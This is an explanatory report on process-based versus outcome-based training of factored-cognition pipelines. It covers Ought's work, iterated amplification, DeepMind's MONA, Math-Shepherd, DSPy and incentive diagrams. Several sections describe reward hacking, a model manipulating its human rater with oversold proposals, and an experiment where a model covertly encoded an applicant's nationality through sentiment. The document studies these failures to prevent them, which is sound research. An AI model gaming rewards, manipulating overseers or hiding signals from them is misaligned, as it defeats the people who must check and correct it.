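# Process-Based and Outcome-Based Training of Factored-Cognition Pipelines

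## Factored cognition and the two ways to train it

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by breaking it into many small, mostly independent subtasks. A person or an AI model works on each subtask separately, often without knowing the larger question, and fixed rules determine how results pass between subtasks and combine into an answer. The subtasks and rules together form a pipeline. A component is the model, or the single model call, that performs one subtask. In current systems, most components are large language models.

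Developers can train a factored-cognition pipeline in two ways. In process-based training, they judge each component's output without looking at the final answer and train the component on that judgement. In outcome-based training, they score the final answer and train the components on that score. When one final score is used to adjust all the trainable components together, this is called end-to-end training. The choice affects how well the pipeline performs, and those who favour process-based training think it also determines whether people can still read and check the intermediate steps.

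### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

A language model is a neural network that, given a text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training changes in small steps. Developers usually train the model first to predict what comes next in a huge body of existing text, and then train it further for the work they want it to do.

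One method for that further training is imitation, a form of supervised learning. Developers collect examples of the output they want, such as questions paired with answers that a competent person wrote, and adjust the weights so that the model gives those answers more probability. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ is the person's answer and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer $y$, then training lowers $-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which reaches zero only if the model would be certain to produce the person's answer. This procedure doesn't measure whether the answer was good, so the model learns the person's mistakes as well as their skill.

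Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developers shift the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is to raise the average score over the answers the model tends to give:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

The simplest version, the policy gradient method, adjusts the weights to make each sampled answer more probable, in proportion to its score. Because nobody has to write down the right answer in advance, the model can arrive at answers that no demonstrator would have thought of, including some that nobody wanted.

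The score $R$ is the reward, and a good deal depends on where it comes from. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by the source of their training signal. A program can compute the result of a game of Go. For driving "well", a human has to judge, or developers have to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements. No single person can take in enough to judge economic policy or the security of a large computer network. For such tasks developers tend to use a short-term proxy, and optimising a proxy hard can go wrong. For example, an agent that maximises user-reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Getting a high score through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it is usually called reward hacking.

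Imitation versus reinforcement is a separate question from process versus outcome, because a developer can reward one step of a task as easily as its end result. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes two ways to train reward models. Outcome supervision gives feedback on a final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning. A reward model that scores individual steps is called a process reward model.

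### Iterated amplification and the founding of Ought

A model trained only to imitate people stops at human level. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary from a 2023 course on AI safety, contrasts this with training a model to maximise a reward, which can take it beyond human level but carries more risk that it will pursue the wrong goal. Factored cognition grew out of an attempt to exceed human level while still learning from people.

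Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification and tested it with colleagues at OpenAI. It starts with a human expert, $H$, and a model, $X$. To answer a hard question, $H$ writes a subquestion, a copy of $X$ answers it, $H$ reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and after a set number of rounds $H$ composes a final answer. $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ denotes $H$ and the copies of $X$ working together. The developers then train $X$ to predict this team's answers. At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ is in effect working alone and can answer only easy questions. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, $H$ can split slightly harder questions into easy ones, $X$ learns the harder answers, and the cycle repeats. To save the expert's time, the developers also train a second model to imitate how $H$ picks subquestions and combines answers, and use it to produce the training data.

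Each round adds a level to the tree of questions that $X$ stands in for. If every question splits into two, twenty rounds correspond to a tree of about a million questions, which one call to the trained model approximates. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved examples. However, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human, and the researchers say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

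In iterated amplification, the finished model $X$ learns to go straight from question to answer instead of keeping the decomposition, and it may reach the answer in a way quite unlike the expert's subquestions. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. Iterated amplification therefore uses factored cognition to make training data. A pipeline, as this report uses the term, keeps the pieces running when people use the system, so that somebody can look at what each one produced.

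Ought took up the question of whether the splitting works at all. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it as a non-profit with the mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 in May 2018, alongside a separate grant from Christiano, who advised the foundation and sat on Ought's board. Stuhlmüller wanted machine learning to help with open-ended questions such as "Should I get this medical procedure?" At the time, researchers knew how to train systems only where they had a clear metric or could easily give feedback on the output.

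In a talk that spring about Ought's project, Stuhlmüller described the basic unit as a workspace. It holds one question, and one person has perhaps fifteen minutes to answer it, take notes or pass subquestions on to others. Each person sees only their own question and the answers to their subquestions. Since each person leaves after a short time, nobody can build up a private understanding of the problem, and everything needed to continue the work has to be written down. In a simple case, one person splits a large multiplication into smaller ones, others work those out, and the first person adds up the results.

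The talk also contained an early form of the contrast between process and outcome. "External supervision" trains an agent to succeed at a task and leaves implicit how it makes decisions, while "internal supervision" also covers its thinking. In later corrections to the transcript, Stuhlmüller said he would be more careful with the phrase "internal supervision", which had combined several ideas. He also narrowed "factored cognition" to a research question: whether, and how, complex cognitive tasks break down into relatively small, meaningful pieces. If they do, that would be relevant to safety, but one would still need to explain how to use this to train a trustworthy system. By the end of that year, Ought (2018) described the pieces as small, mostly context-free and open to supervision by people "who don't know the big picture". Ought ran experiments on decomposition with human volunteers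 and later built Elicit, an AI research assistant. It then spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, selling it the intellectual property and transferring most of the staff (Ought, 2023).

### A literature review as a pipeline

The terms "process-based" and "outcome-based" took their present shape in April 2022, when Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun published Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The essay explains why Ought had committed itself to the first of the two, so it is advocacy as well as analysis. Its authors claim almost no new ideas, and give the main credit for any that are new to Christiano and to the researcher Jon Uesato. Its main worked case is a small literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them:

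1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, which benefits, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Judge each study. Does it address this question, in a population similar to the reader? Is it a randomised controlled trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials? Is the risk of bias acceptable?
4. Discard every study that fails any of these tests.
5. Synthesize the remaining studies into a summary that explains the evidence. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

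Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is far from a great process. It is a good example because someone who doesn't know nutrition science can see what each step is for. As a pipeline, it needs a component to clarify, one to search, several calls to judge each study, and a component to synthesize. A rule can do the discarding without a model, by keeping a study only if every judgement is positive. If the search finds forty papers and the pipeline makes three judging calls on each, the review takes 123 model calls, counting one each for clarifying, searching and synthesizing.

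To train this pipeline on process, the developers have each call graded separately. For the call that decides whether a paper reports a randomised trial, a reviewer reads the paper, or the relevant part of it, and marks the answer right or wrong. For the search, a librarian might judge whether the queries suited the clarified question. Each mark can serve as a reward, or the reviewers can write better answers for the component to imitate. Reviewers also grade the synthesizing component on whether its summary fits the studies it received, but they can grade the earlier calls without reading that summary.

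To train the same pipeline on outcomes, the developers run all 123 calls and give the final summary one score, which all the calls share. The score might be a user's rating or a measure of agreement with a conclusion experts have already reached. If $x_i$ is the input to call $i$ and $y_i$ its output, process-based training raises the average of a separate reward $r_i(x_i, y_i)$ for each call, whereas end-to-end training adjusts every component at once to raise the average of a single reward $R$ on the final summary. In any one review, a judging call that mistook an observational study for a randomised trial gets the same reward as one that classified its study correctly. Over many reviews the noise in each call's reward averages out, and training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to raise the final score.

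The two methods also require different feedback. For process-based training, developers need people or models that can say what a good step looks like, and they need a great many of these judgements. For outcome-based training, they need only a single score per review, but someone has to be able to give it. It might take months to find out whether the supplements helped the reader, and the developers may never learn the answer. In that case, the score on the summary is itself a proxy for whether the supplements helped.

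### From MuZero to WebGPT

Stuhlmüller and Byun place real systems along a spectrum between the two methods. At the outcome end they put MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games to learn from or hard-coded rules. MuZero has three networks. One turns what the program observes into an internal state, a second produces the next state from a state and an action, and a third estimates how promising a state is and which moves to consider. The developers trained all three jointly to maximise expected reward and to be consistent with one another. Nothing in that training requires the internal state to correspond to anything a chess player would recognise, so although a diagram of MuZero appears to show a readable model of the world, the designers' labels are no guide to what the networks represent.

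A question-answering system near the other end might have one network that turns questions into web searches, another that picks relevant extracts from the results, and a third that condenses long answers into short ones. Each learns separately from human demonstrations or feedback, so its output has to make sense to the people who supply them. Stuhlmüller and Byun place WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering, between the two ends. It learns whatever search strategies lead to highly rated final answers, rather than copying how people phrase their searches. The equivalent in the iron example would be to train the judging calls on the reviewers' marks and the search on the summary's score.

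In their business adviser example, an outcome-based adviser learns from returns, and so from decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that a well-equipped human supervisor thinks are good before seeing the results. A mixed version collects several options that look about equally good in advance, then uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among them.

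How process-based a system is also depends on the scale at which you look at it. In Eric Drexler's proposal for an economy of specialised AI services, every service has a clear role, but each may learn its role from outcomes. And inside any neural network, as the essay acknowledges, the weights take whatever values make the whole network work well. A literature-review pipeline trained entirely on process would still be made of opaque parts, because process-based training supervises only the text that passes between them.

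Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most practical systems to fall between process-based and outcome-based training, and the dispute is over how far towards outcomes these systems can safely go. They argue that supervising process extends machine learning to tasks with no outcome data and gives a powerful system no final measure to game. One reader replied that anyone running such a pipeline would face strong pressure to optimise it end-to-end anyway. Another doubted that a complicated modular process is easier to understand or make safe than a system trained for one known result.

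## What it means to supervise a subtask on its own merits

Researchers have used "process-based" for at least four ways of training a model, so it is easy to mistake an argument for one of them for an argument for another. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this mistake, and reports in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that it took him many hours and a 7,000-word exchange of comments to work out what Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, meant by the term.

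### Four ideas under one name

Stuhlmüller and Byun compare process-based systems to work that people trust before they see a result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they had a good understanding of its modules and deployment plan. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the state of the Earth's magnetic field when they settled. In a process-based system, as Stuhlmüller and Byun describe it, people split a task in a way they can follow and directly supervise each reasoning step. Every component has a role that makes sense apart from the overall objective. They also want to limit "black-box compute", the computation inside a component that nobody can read. The system may split tasks itself, since people can supervise the splitting as another subtask.

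Karnofsky cited their essay when he took up the term, though he credits the idea mainly to Christiano. His version allows long stretches of unreadable reasoning, which they want to limit. As Byrnes reconstructs it, the model works for a while, proposes a step, carries it out and starts again. While working out what to propose, it can't interact with the outside world, for example by sending data to the internet or talking to anyone, but it may read a stored copy of the web. Occasionally the overseers pause the run just before a proposed step, judge how reasonable the step looks, and train the model on that judgement. The update applies only to what the model did since its previous step. The model could spend five hours on reasoning that no human can read, then propose an email, and training it this way would still count as process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense.

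Byrnes at first found the name "almost a shell game" because the list of proposed steps looks like a process, but each proposal is the outcome of hidden work. He later concluded that Karnofsky's scheme is meant to stop training from rewarding small acts of manipulation or power-seeking in the world that the overseers fail to notice, rather than to expose the hidden work.

Researchers on mathematical reasoning use "process supervision" to mean labeling the steps of a written solution for correctness. OpenAI claims that such labels directly reward a model for following an aligned chain of thought and make its reasoning more likely to be interpretable. But one model usually writes all the steps with the whole problem in view, so there may be no pipeline. Developers can use the labels to pick the best of several finished solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, where each step may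 still get credit for what comes after it.

Google DeepMind's version is called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave it a precise objective in *MONA*. It closely resembles Karnofsky's version. When Byrnes asked whether MONA was the idea he had described, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, said it was. Shah had probably got the idea from Christiano, either directly or through the researcher Jon Uesato.

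### MONA's objective

Suppose an agent works through a task in steps numbered up to $T$. At step $i$ it is in a state $s_i$, which covers everything it has to go on, and it can take various actions $a$. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training adjusts this rule. The reward for taking action $a$ in that state is $r(s_i, a)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that satisfies

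$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\arg\max_a$ means "the action that makes the bracket largest", and the sum runs over every later step $j$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tau}$ averages over the ways the rest of the task could go when the policy $\pi$ picks the later actions and the environment responds with probabilities $\tau$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The best action is therefore the one with the highest total of immediate reward and expected discounted future reward.

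MONA replaces this with

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is approval. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. Removing the sum over later steps makes the optimization myopic, just as setting $\gamma$ to zero would. Training on immediate reward alone would give the agent no incentive to prepare for later steps. Approval restores foresight through the overseer's predictions. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, call this "foresight-via-reward", in contrast to the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary reinforcement learning.

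The iron-supplement review illustrates the difference, using invented numbers. A librarian gives search query A a mark of 0.9 and query B only 0.6, because query B turns up mostly enthusiastic abstracts. Users like enthusiastic summaries, so they rate the final summary 0.5 after query A and 1.0 after query B. If $\gamma$ is 1, ordinary reinforcement learning compares $0.9+0.5=1.4$ with $0.6+1.0=1.6$ and makes query B more likely. Given the same marks from the librarian, MONA compares 0.9 with 0.6 and makes query A more likely. Even if different models do the search and the synthesis, query B becomes more likely if the developers add the summary's rating to the search component's reward.

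Farquhar and colleagues make the same criticism of process supervision as it is often practised. If developers reward each step but still pass later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns a process that both looks good and brings a high final reward, which can include strategies no overseer would detect. Their main experiments gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning identical feedback and changed only how far rewards were passed back. Developers can also choose a point in between by crediting each action with the rewards from a fixed number of following steps and replacing later rewards with approval.

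Unlike an ordinary reward, approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. The overseer can take as long as they like and use any help, including the agent's own explanation, a prediction market or a research project. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out process rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

In practice this is a matter of degree, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. In the most cautious, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help. In the next, which they expect will often be the right choice, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. In a less cautious version, the overseer or an AI model finishes the task in a simulator, and the approval depends on the result. In the least cautious, the overseer plays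 the task out in the real environment and calculates the approval from the final reward, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Shah would relax the rule a little for an agent that operates a computer, by letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each action. He thinks this is safe and would prevent silly mistakes.

### Four questions

Each of these versions fixes something that another leaves open. Putting their requirements side by side gives four questions to ask of any training set-up that claims to be process-based:

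1. Does the judgement of a step depend on what happened later?
2. How far back does the training pass credit?
3. How much unseen computation lies inside one step?
4. Does the subtask make sense to someone who doesn't know the final goal?

| Version | Judgement depends on later events? | How far credit travels | Unseen computation in a step | Subtask makes sense alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuhlmüller and Byun | No | Each component learns from feedback on its own work | As little as possible | Yes |
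| Karnofsky, according to Byrnes | No, the audit comes before the step | Back to the end of the previous step | No limit, if the model has no contact with the world | Not required |
| Correctness labels on steps | No, if a person judges the step by reading it | Left open | Left open | Not required |
| MONA | No | The current action only | As much as the overseer can evaluate | Not required |

Whether training is process-based, in the sense defined at the start, depends on whether the judgement relies on later events and on how far credit propagates. A set-up has to pass both tests, as the librarian's marks show. Unseen computation and the independence of the subtask instead affect how much a person learns about the system from reading and judging its steps.

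MONA and the literature review differ in whether the supervisor needs to know the overall goal. A reviewer can decide whether a paper reports a randomised trial without having heard of iron supplements. A MONA overseer has to know the goal, because approval is an estimate of how much an action helps to reach it. MONA can therefore supervise an agent whose work nobody has factored into independent pieces, but its overseer needs a wider view of the task than the people Ought described, who "don't know the big picture".

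### Step labels computed from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, particularly for hard mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to produce them automatically, and described the result as a "process-oriented" reward model. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step $i$ of a solution, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution from that point $N$ times. A program compares each of the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the known correct answer $a^*$. The "soft" label is the share that match:

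$$y_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j=a^*)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The "hard" label is 1 if any of the answers matches and 0 if none does. With the eight completions that Wang and colleagues used, a step that leads to two correct answers gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. They trained their process reward model on hard labels, because these fitted standard training software, and used about 170,000 solutions from one set of problems and 270,000 from another. The reward model then scored each step of the solutions that other models wrote, and reinforcement learning paid out a reward at the end of every step.

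This procedure doesn't check whether the step is right. A step with an arithmetic slip gets a hard label of 1 if one completion in eight recovers from it, and a sound step gets 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. Wang and colleagues accept that their definition introduces some noise, but report that it still produces a good reward model.

The label is also an outcome signal for a more basic reason. As $N$ grows, the soft label approaches the probability that the completer reaches the correct answer from that point, which is the expected final reward if a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. A model that maximised such labels one step at a time, with no credit passed back, would still learn whatever tends to produce correct final answers, because the judgement of each step depends on the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods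 their rule on approval excludes, and in one of their experiments reward hacking returned when they computed approval by having a frozen model finish the task.

A librarian's marks also carry some information about outcomes, since she learned from years of searches which queries work. But she judges each query for reasons she could give. Under MONA, the overseer approves an action only to the extent that they can see why it would help. If the reward is instead the completer's success rate, a step can score well for reasons nobody has noticed.

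This case is less of a problem under Karnofsky's version. A written solution to a maths problem has no effect on the world, so the model can't be trained on real-world consequences, and the danger that worried him is mostly absent. If we applied the same method to the iron review, running the rest of the pipeline eight times for each search query and averaging users' ratings, the labels would depend on how people reacted. A query could then earn a high label by leading to summaries that flatter their readers.

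### Prompts and transcripts picked for success

DSPy (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) is a programming framework for building pipelines of language-model calls. The developer declares what each component does in a short form like "context, question -> answer", and the model infers the role of each piece of text from the field names. Anyone reading the program can see what every part is for. As written, the program looks much like the decomposed systems that Stuhlmüller and Byun recommend.

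For tuning, however, the developer supplies some training questions and a metric for the whole program, usually with correct answers only for the final output. An optimizer runs the program on these questions, records each component's inputs and outputs, and keeps the records from runs that satisfied the metric. These become worked examples in the components' prompts, or training data for smaller models that take over some of the steps. Khattab and colleagues present the lack of step labels as a benefit, because a developer who changes the pipeline only has to run the optimizer again.

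With the usual labels, this is outcome-based training. Suppose a judging call in a review mistakes an observational study for a randomised trial, but the final summary is still correct. The optimizer can put the mistake into the prompt as an example for later calls to copy. The field is still named "randomised trial", but whether the component follows that name depends on which runs scored well.

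This is a feature of the metric, so developers can use the same software for process-based training. *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes optimizers that tune one module, several, or the entire pipeline. If the metric for the judging module is a reviewer's verdict on that module's answers, the signal is local. Prompt tuning also makes unseen computation less of a concern, because the optimizer leaves the model's weights alone and records its changes as text. Someone can read the examples it picked and delete the bad ones.

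Imitating successful transcripts raises the same issue without the prompts. Developers have a model write many attempts at a task, throw away the failures and train the model to imitate the rest. It can look like the safe, conservative kind of learning, since there are no explicit rewards. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 when attempt $y$ at question $x$ succeeds and 0 when it fails. Imitation raises the log-probability of the attempts the developers kept, so the first adjustment to the weights goes, on average, in the direction

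$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which changing the weights increases a quantity fastest, and $J$ is the average score that reinforcement learning tries to raise. Leaving aside a constant factor for the share of attempts that succeed, this is the policy gradient method with a reward of 0 or 1. Every step in a successful transcript gets the same push, including the steps that were wrong or beside the point. Imitation is process-based only if whoever picks the examples does so before seeing how they turned out, as in Stuhlmüller and Byun's business adviser, which copies decisions that looked good in advance.

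### Clear roles, outcome-trained parts

Math-Shepherd and DSPy use outcomes to train steps that look local. Eric Drexler's AI services, by contrast, have clear roles, and the outcome-based training happens inside each service. Stuhlmüller and Byun place these services between process and outcomes.

Suppose the search component of the iron review is such a service. It runs two hundred queries in a session, and its developers reward it for the share of useful papers in its final list. This reward is local relative to the rest of the pipeline, because it doesn't depend on the summary and no credit passes between the service and the other components. But inside the service, all two hundred queries share one score. Byrnes raised this objection when he called the name "process-based" a shell game, and it applies to any component that does more than a trivial amount of work. The name has a definite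 meaning only once someone has specified how large a step is.

Farquhar and colleagues advise that a step should be no larger than the designers can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one go. A session of read-only searches could reasonably count as a single step, but a service that runs an advertising campaign for three months, with access to money and customers, could not. The service would also fail Karnofsky's test, however clear its role in the larger system, because its reward would arrive after a long run of actions in the world.

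A pipeline can also be supervised locally at every step and still start from a model that was trained on outcomes. A reader of Ought's essay raised the related question of whether fine-tuned models, which inherit most of their abilities from a general model that someone else trained, have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems. For their coding experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started from a Gemini model already so well tuned for programming that they had to tell it to behave like a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

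The four questions classify how a pipeline is trained, but they reveal less about how the model will behave. If reviewers mark each component's output without seeing the final summary, and no credit passes between components, the training is process-based, and nothing in it rewards a component for influencing the summary. But the model starts with the habits it already had. If earlier training taught it that confident wording pleases graders, it will write that way in the synthesizing call, and reviewers will correct this only where they notice it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that MONA removes an incentive but can't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may pursue reward hacks that its current training doesn't encourage.

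## Why local supervision is said to keep a pipeline inspectable and bounded

Stuhlmüller and Byun claim that process-based training does more than remove an incentive, and they call it "safety by construction". Nobody knows how to write down an objective like "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them", so developers train on proxies that can't fully separate what seems good from what is good. A capable enough system will raise the proxy by whatever route is easiest, and if that means compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, they expect the system to do so eventually. If people instead understand the role of every component, and have built each one based on arguments that it will fill its role, they write that "we may be able to avoid this failure mode".

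The "may" covers several steps that can fail separately. With "local supervision" as shorthand for training every component on process, the argument has four premises:

1. People can split a long task into subtasks that they can judge separately.
2. A component that training judges only on its own output has no trained reason to influence anything further.
3. If every component fills its role, a person who reads the outputs can explain the result.
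4. Training on final results pushes outputs away from their roles.

Therefore a pipeline stays inspectable and bounded only if its developers supervise it locally.

The premises about splitting, roles and final results come from Ought's essay, and the work on MONA gives the most precise version of the one about incentives. Premises 1 and 4 are largely questions for experiment, while debate over the other two has relied mostly on argument.

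The conclusion makes local supervision a requirement but leaves open whether it is enough, so showing that a locally supervised component can still misbehave doesn't refute it. A critic would have to show that developers can train a pipeline on outcomes and keep it just as inspectable and bounded (perhaps with tools that read a network's internal computations), or that local supervision has no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar, modest claim about MONA, which they say "may be necessary (but not sufficient)" if models become able to copy themselves and people can no longer detect or patch some of their reward hacks. For current systems, they think MONA is probably unnecessary and would try more monitoring first.

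### What a component can gain

Premise 2 is a claim about incentives. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to identify incentives from a diagram. A causal influence diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, the things that decision might affect, and the utility that training pushes the agent to raise. Arrows run from causes to effects. The arrows alone are enough to determine which nodes the agent can have an incentive to observe and which it can have an incentive to control. A designer can use this to decide where to put safeguards, for example to keep a program that sorts job applications from using ethnicity, or to keep a reinforcement learning agent from taking control of its own reward mechanism.

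In a diagram of the iron-supplement review, arrows lead from the search query to the papers it finds, then to the judgements of those papers, then to the summary, and finally to the user's rating. End-to-end training uses that rating as the search component's utility. Under process-based training, the utility is the librarian's mark, which has an arrow directly from the query.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) contains the test that matters here. A diagram with one decision $D$ admits an "instrumental control incentive" on a node $X$ exactly when some path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility $U$:

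$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U$$

"Admits" means that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would create the incentive. The incentive is therefore possible if there is a path and impossible if there isn't. Under end-to-end training, the papers, the judgements and the summary all lie between the query and the rating, and the search component can gain by steering any of them. If a librarian marks the query alone, none of them lies between the query and her mark. If she marks the query by the list of papers it returns, the list joins the path, which is acceptable because affecting that list is the search component's job.

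The test counts a variable only if the decision can affect it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduced this restriction because an earlier definition counted any variable the agent would benefit from manipulating at will, including events it could not bring about. A developer can therefore remove a control incentive either by cutting a component's channels to the world or by changing its reward. Karnofsky's scheme does both. The model has no outside contact while it reasons, and the training signal stops at the previous step.

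Farquhar and colleagues apply the test to a task with $T$ steps. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns the moment when an agent takes action $a_i$. A MONA agent then has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and on none of the later states $s_{i+1},\dots,s_T$ or later rewards $r_{i+1},\dots,r_T$. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on every state and reward from $s_i$ and $r_i$ to the end. (The diagram puts $s_i$ after the action, so here it has to mean the situation that the overseer judges, with the action already in it.)

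The proof only follows arrows. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, each reward $r_j$ from step $i$ onwards is a utility for the current decision, and a path leads to it through all the states in between:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

Under MONA, the decision has only two utilities, the immediate reward and the approval, and the path to each runs only through $s_i$. The action still affects later states, but neither utility is downstream of those states, so the agent gains nothing by trying to influence them.

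The theorem does not remove the incentive to influence approval itself, so a MONA agent can gain by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well when it won't. Byrnes expects the same problem in Karnofsky's scheme and describes how it might develop. The model learns to explain its proposals clearly, its explanations become more elaborate and subtly manipulative, and where auditors can't check for themselves, the explanations become disinformation. Karnofsky thinks a habit of overselling proposals isn't the sort of inclination that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes leans towards agreeing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly accepts that a highly powerful agent could exploit approval, but says myopic training greatly reduces the scope for such failures. Calling a component bounded therefore means that it may try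 to fool its own judge, but training gives it no reason to go further.

### When the diagram leaves out an arrow

The theorem can be relied on only if the diagram shows the pipeline's true causal structure. *Agent Incentives* includes pairs of diagrams that give identical probabilities for every event whatever the agent does, although only one of each pair shows the full causal structure and gets the incentives right. A developer therefore can't confirm a diagram just by checking that it fits the data. If the librarian in the iron review reads the finished summary before marking the query, the diagram needs an arrow from the summary to her mark, and the path from the query to the mark again runs through the whole chain. The same happens, less visibly, if she adjusts her marks in response to users' complaints.

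In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a second step makes the loan decision from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicts the correct decision and cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time, so a rewrite that still conveys nationality can earn much more reward. In one version, a frozen model made the decision from each rewrite, and the score of that decision served as the approval for the rewriting step. Optimization was still myopic, but the model learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of its rewrite, and the frozen model used that signal. In the diagram, the frozen model's decision sits between the action and the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control it.

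An agent's behaviour can depart from its incentives, even when the diagram describing them is correct. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that myopic optimization rules out any class of reward hacks. An agent may take the first step of a long hack because that step happens to earn a high immediate reward, and then need little foresight to finish. They also built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects the best possible total, 91, and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. So long-run reward can rise or fall as the horizon lengthens. They consider a hack found by accident much less dangerous than one found by search, because few strategies that look good but turn out badly are easy to stumble into.

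### Ngo's case against myopic training

The critics Farquhar and colleagues cite include the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote *Arguments against myopic training* in 2020. If Ngo is right, local supervision has large drawbacks and little benefit, which would cast doubt on the conclusion as well as premise 2.

The drawback is that someone has to predict which steps will turn out well. To train its Go program, AlphaGo, DeepMind needed a rule for who had won. With approval alone, its developers would have had to understand the merits of each move in advance, which Ngo thinks would have delayed the program by years or decades.

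Ngo's doubt about the gain begins with some algebra. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval that an overseer gives to action $a$ in state $s$. For every such $M$ there is a reward function that makes ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes the whole future into account, prefer exactly the same actions:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, so the agent's reward is the approval for its action minus the discounted best approval available in $s'$. Say query A gets an approval of 0.9 and leads to a state where the best action would get 0.8, while query B gets 0.6 and leads to a state where the best action would get 0.5. With $\gamma=1$, both queries have a converted reward of 0.1. An agent that sums future rewards assigns A a value of $0.1+0.8=0.9$ and B a value of $0.1+0.5=0.6$, which are the original approvals.

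Ngo concludes that a short horizon can't by itself prevent long-term planning. If approval tracks long-run results well, a model earns approval by working out those results, as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the conversion to a reward function proves too much. A policy trained on random scores is also optimal for some reward function, but nobody expects random behaviour to seek power. Turner's objection seems right to me, but it doesn't show that a short horizon is enough to prevent long-term planning.

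The algebra shows that any safety must come from what goes into the approvals, and Turner's example shows that the approvals people give may differ considerably from the rewards they write.

Ngo notes that the equivalence also fails when an agent can affect its own training. If an action inflates the rewards at later steps, ordinary reinforcement learning draws the agent towards those steps, but myopic training doesn't. Theorem 3.1 describes this difference. Ngo thinks it matters little for code tampering, because an agent is very unlikely to discover how to rewrite its training program through random exploration, and an agent that succeeded must have intended to.

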